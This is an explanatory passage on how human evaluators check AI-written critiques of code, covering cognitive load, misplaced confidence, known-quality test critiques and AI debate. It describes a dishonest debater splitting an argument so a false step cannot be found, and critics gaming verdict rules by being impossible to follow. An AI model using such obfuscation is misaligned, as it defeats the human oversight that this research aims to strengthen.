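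A high reported load may mean that the evaluator was doing the job well. Finding all five places where the banking program writes to its cache takes more effort than trusting the critic's list, and in the checklist experiment on code review, developers who reported a higher load did better on the small change. Endres, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Developing the Mental Effort and Load–Translingual Scale (MEL-TS)*, separate the effort people choose to invest from the load they passively feel. An organiser could ask about the two separately, with "How hard did you work on this?" and "How hard was it to follow?" High difficulty with low effort suggests that the evaluator gave up. If both are high, the organiser still has to look at the verdict and the reasons for it.

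More detailed questions may not help. *A Systematic Meta-analysis of the Reliability and Validity of Subjective Cognitive Load* (Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues, 2022) examined four questionnaires that ask separately about intrinsic, extraneous and germane load. People answered related questions consistently, but the correlations between the types of load partly contradicted the theory. The researchers doubt that learners can always tell the types apart.

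A secondary task measures load as it happens. If someone reacts more slowly to the colour change while reading step C, that step is probably using more of their working memory. But reacting could make an evaluator who is holding two bank balances in mind forget one of them. The method is therefore better suited to a trial run, where the organiser wants to find the hardest step of a critique, than to a session that produces real verdicts.

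Physiological signs don't interrupt the reader, but they are hard to interpret. According to *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response*, hard mental work widens the pupils by up to 0.5 mm, while changes in lighting can widen them by about 6 mm, so a passing cloud could easily hide the effect of a difficult paragraph. *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* adds that it is hard to tell what triggered a bodily change and impossible to tell which type of load it reflects.

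*The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load* (Ayres, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 experiments in which the same people did tasks of varying complexity. Nearly all the physiological measures had some validity, but they differed a lot in how well they detected small changes. How closely such measures agree with people's own ratings also depends on the task. When people with different amounts of medical experience answered questions, an eye-tracking measure correlated with their ratings at 0.83 on arithmetic and 0.61 on medicine, which is more like checking a critique.

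### Inferring load from the result

In many studies, researchers never measure load. They infer a higher load from poorer learning, then use it to explain the poorer learning. De Jong objects that this reasoning is uncertain and comes after the fact. In one of his examples, students who practised on more varied problems reported a higher load but did better on new problems. Sweller and colleagues concluded that the extra load must have been the useful kind. In a later study, varied practice improved performance without raising reported load, which casts doubt on that explanation.

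Reported load doesn't always match performance. De Jong lists 14 studies in which groups performed differently but reported similar loads, and two in which they reported different loads but performed alike. The researchers usually blamed outside factors such as motivation and never questioned the rating scale.

Defenders of the theory reply that they can estimate load before an experiment by counting interacting elements. Chen and colleagues point to four experiments from 1994, in which Sweller and Paul Chandler counted the elements that novices had to combine when learning to use computer programs. Splitting or repeating information made a large difference when the count was high and none when it was low. This prediction could have failed, so the reply holds for studies that count elements first, but not for those that infer load from test scores.

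An organiser can't conclude from a wrong verdict alone that the evaluator was overloaded, because the evaluator may have hurried, misread a line or trusted the critic. Overload becomes a better explanation if wrong verdicts are concentrated among critiques that had a high count before anyone read them.

### Confidence before and after checking

Asking evaluators how sure they are seems simpler but may mislead, because people judge how well they have learned something partly by how easy it felt. A meta-analysis found a correlation of −0.35 between mental effort and such judgements. A later paper, *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024), concludes that effort is related to actual learning only indirectly. A smoothly written critique could therefore make an evaluator confident without improving the verdict.

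In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two possible answers and was about law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. In the first study, people chatted with the AI, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. In the second, people read the AI's written answer and then researched the question online, and half also got a list of AI-written questions to look into.

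| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 people recruited online | 106 freelancers |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48 |
| Time per question | About 7 minutes | About 20 minutes of research |
| Extra help tested | Arguments for both answers | Suggested research questions |
| Accuracy with the extra help | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy without it | 69% | 74% |
| Accuracy of the AI's own answers | 75% | 75% |

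Neither kind of help significantly improved overall accuracy. In the first study, people started at 55% and finished at 71%, which was significantly worse than if they had accepted the AI's answer every time. They had some ability to tell when the AI was right. Someone who began undecided would, on average, have ended up giving the AI's answer about an 82% probability when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

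They also read the 72 conversations in which the person reached the right answer even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the AI simply switched to supporting the right answer. Looking for contradictions may work less well on a critique that is wrong but consistent.

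The second study gave people more time, access to the web and better pay. They recorded their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and again after researching the question themselves. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

On average, the research raised the probability that people assigned to the correct answer. But the AI was right three times out of four, so people would also have improved on average if they had only become surer of whatever it told them.

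Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. That is plausible, but websites may also mislead people on the same questions that misled the AI. Ten other people answered the questions using the web but no AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer lowered the others' scores. Whatever the cause, an evaluator's confidence after checking is poor evidence that the critique is right.

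In the stale-balance critique, the evaluator might confirm the five-second refresh, then find the line where the transfer routine reads the cache, and feel more confident after each check. But if the critic is wrong that withdrawals don't change the cache, neither check would reveal the error. The organiser could ask "Which fact, if false, would invalidate this critique, and what did you find when you checked it?" instead of "How sure are you?"

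### Testing with critiques of known quality

A more direct test is to mix in critiques that the organiser already knows to be right or wrong. A hit is a correct critique that the evaluator accepts, and a false alarm is a mistaken one that the evaluator accepts. Suppose an evaluator judges ten of each early on and another ten of each later:

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
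| False alarms | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Accepted critiques that are correct | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Rejected critiques that are mistaken | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Right verdicts | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

An organiser who tested only with correct critiques would see no change, even though the share of accepted critiques that are right has fallen from 80% to 57%.

The evaluator also seems to have become worse at telling correct critiques from mistaken ones. If the evaluator had only become readier to say yes, the hit rate should have risen too, to about 97% under the signal detection model, but it stayed at 80%. Overload could cause this decline, but so could tiredness or hurry.

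The percentages depend on the mix of critiques. If 80 of 100 real critiques are correct, an accepted critique would be right 94% of the time early on and 84% later. Rejections would be much less reliable, since half of them early on and two thirds later would be of correct critiques. The early evaluator would get 80 of the 100 verdicts right, the same number as someone who accepted everything without reading it. This evaluator would catch 16 of the 20 mistaken critiques but also reject 16 correct ones.

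Ten critiques of each kind are also too few for firm conclusions about one person. Even if the evaluator hadn't changed, a gap as large as two versus six false alarms would turn up by chance about 17% of the time. If three evaluators showed the same pattern, the chance would fall below 1%.

At 20 minutes each, the 40 known critiques in the example would also take over 13 hours to evaluate. If a session has four critiques, including one known critique per session and pooling the results across evaluators is more practical. "Early" and "later" can then mean first and last in the session, with each known critique placed first for some evaluators and last for others.

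Correct test critiques can describe flaws that someone has already reproduced. The organiser can make a mistaken one by changing a single fact in a correct critique, such as which cache it refers to. The mistaken critique should be as hard to follow as the real ones, or the test will only measure how well evaluators judge easy critiques. Evaluators should know that some critiques are tests, but not which ones.

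### What to do when a critique won't go in

The right response depends on where the evaluator got stuck:

| What the evaluator reports | Response |
|---|---|
| "I understood this step a minute ago and now I've lost it." | Pause, then restart from the last written result |
| "Each step looks true, but I can't see how they fit together." | Reread in parts, and write down the result of each |
| "There is too much here to check in the time." | Give the parts to different people, and have one person join them |
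| "I don't know how this kind of cache works." | Ask a specialist |
| "I've tried all that and still can't tell." | Record "could not verify" |

An evaluator who consults a specialist should ask a narrow question, such as "Does every withdrawal update the cache that the transfer routine reads?" The specialist may need only five minutes to answer it, and the evaluator can then treat that point as settled. A specialist asked "Is this critique right?" has to redo the evaluation from the beginning.

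"Could not verify" is a verdict about the checking, so the evaluator should state what is missing. The next person can start from "Couldn't establish whether anything rechecks the balance before a transfer", but not from "Too complicated", though that may be a reason for the organiser to divide the critique further.

This third verdict can make the other two more reliable. Suppose the evaluator had recorded "could not verify" for two of the eight correct critiques they accepted in the later set above, and for four of the six mistaken ones they accepted. They would then have accepted six correct critiques and two mistaken ones, raising the share of accepted critiques that were correct from 57% to 75%. Someone else would have to settle the six they could not verify.

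An evaluator could also use the verdict to avoid hard work. Organisers can use the known critiques to check for this too, by counting how often each evaluator fails to verify something that others settle in a few minutes. They should report these verdicts separately, because dropping them from the results would make an evaluator who judges only the easiest critiques look excellent.

### Acting on an unverified critique

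Someone may still have to decide whether to release the banking program. Acting on the critique if it is false means repairing sound work and perhaps introducing a new fault, while dismissing it if it is true leaves customers able to overdraw their accounts.

If a needless repair would waste two days of work and a missed flaw would waste 18, the repair is worth making whenever the critique has more than a 10% chance of being right (2 divided by 2 + 18). If those figures were swapped, the threshold would be 90%. The chance that applies here is for critiques that evaluators couldn't absorb, and it may be well below the 80% or so for critiques in general. An organiser can estimate it from the unverified critiques that specialists later settled.

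A standing rule for critiques the evaluator couldn't absorb also changes how critics write. If such critiques always count as true, a critic can win by being impossible to follow, but if they always count as false, critics will stop reporting flaws that take a long argument to explain, including many delocalised ones. The problem is worse when the verdicts train an AI critic, because training would reinforce whichever habit the rule rewards. It is better to record "could not verify" and make the practical decision separately, so that the bank can delay the release without anyone having to say that the flaw is real.

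### Arguments too large to search

Some arguments can't be verified, no matter how well someone divides them. Researchers encountered this problem, called the obfuscated arguments problem, in AI debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to challenge, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. But a dishonest debater can divide the claim so that one of the parts is false and nobody can find out which.

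*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can divide all the smaller numbers into ranges and say that none of them contains a factor. The test shows that at least one of these statements is false, but no one can tell which.

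If a critique has 200 plausible steps and one is wrong, an evaluator who checks 20 at random would find the error only 10% of the time. Failing to find an error this way is therefore weak evidence that the critique is sound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the second debater, the estimator, give each smaller claim a probability instead of finding the false one. The first debater, the prover, then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. A prover who has hidden an error too well for either side to find can't do this reliably, so hiding the error gains little. They proved that an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

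To show that an honest prover wins, the theorem assumes that the prover can correctly answer every smaller question in its own argument and that the judge is right about the small questions at the end. It also assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a 5% doubt about each study creates at most a 20% doubt that the majority supports it. If a true argument isn't stable, the method rejects it because it can't distinguish it from a false one.

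By this measure, the stale-balance critique is as unstable as a six-fact argument can be, because it needs all six facts. A 5% doubt about each can add up to a 30% doubt about the overdraft. Tests that each produce the overdraft in a different way would make the argument more stable, since the conclusion would still hold if any one of them failed. When evaluators can't verify a long critique, asking the critic for such tests is probably more useful than asking for a fuller explanation.
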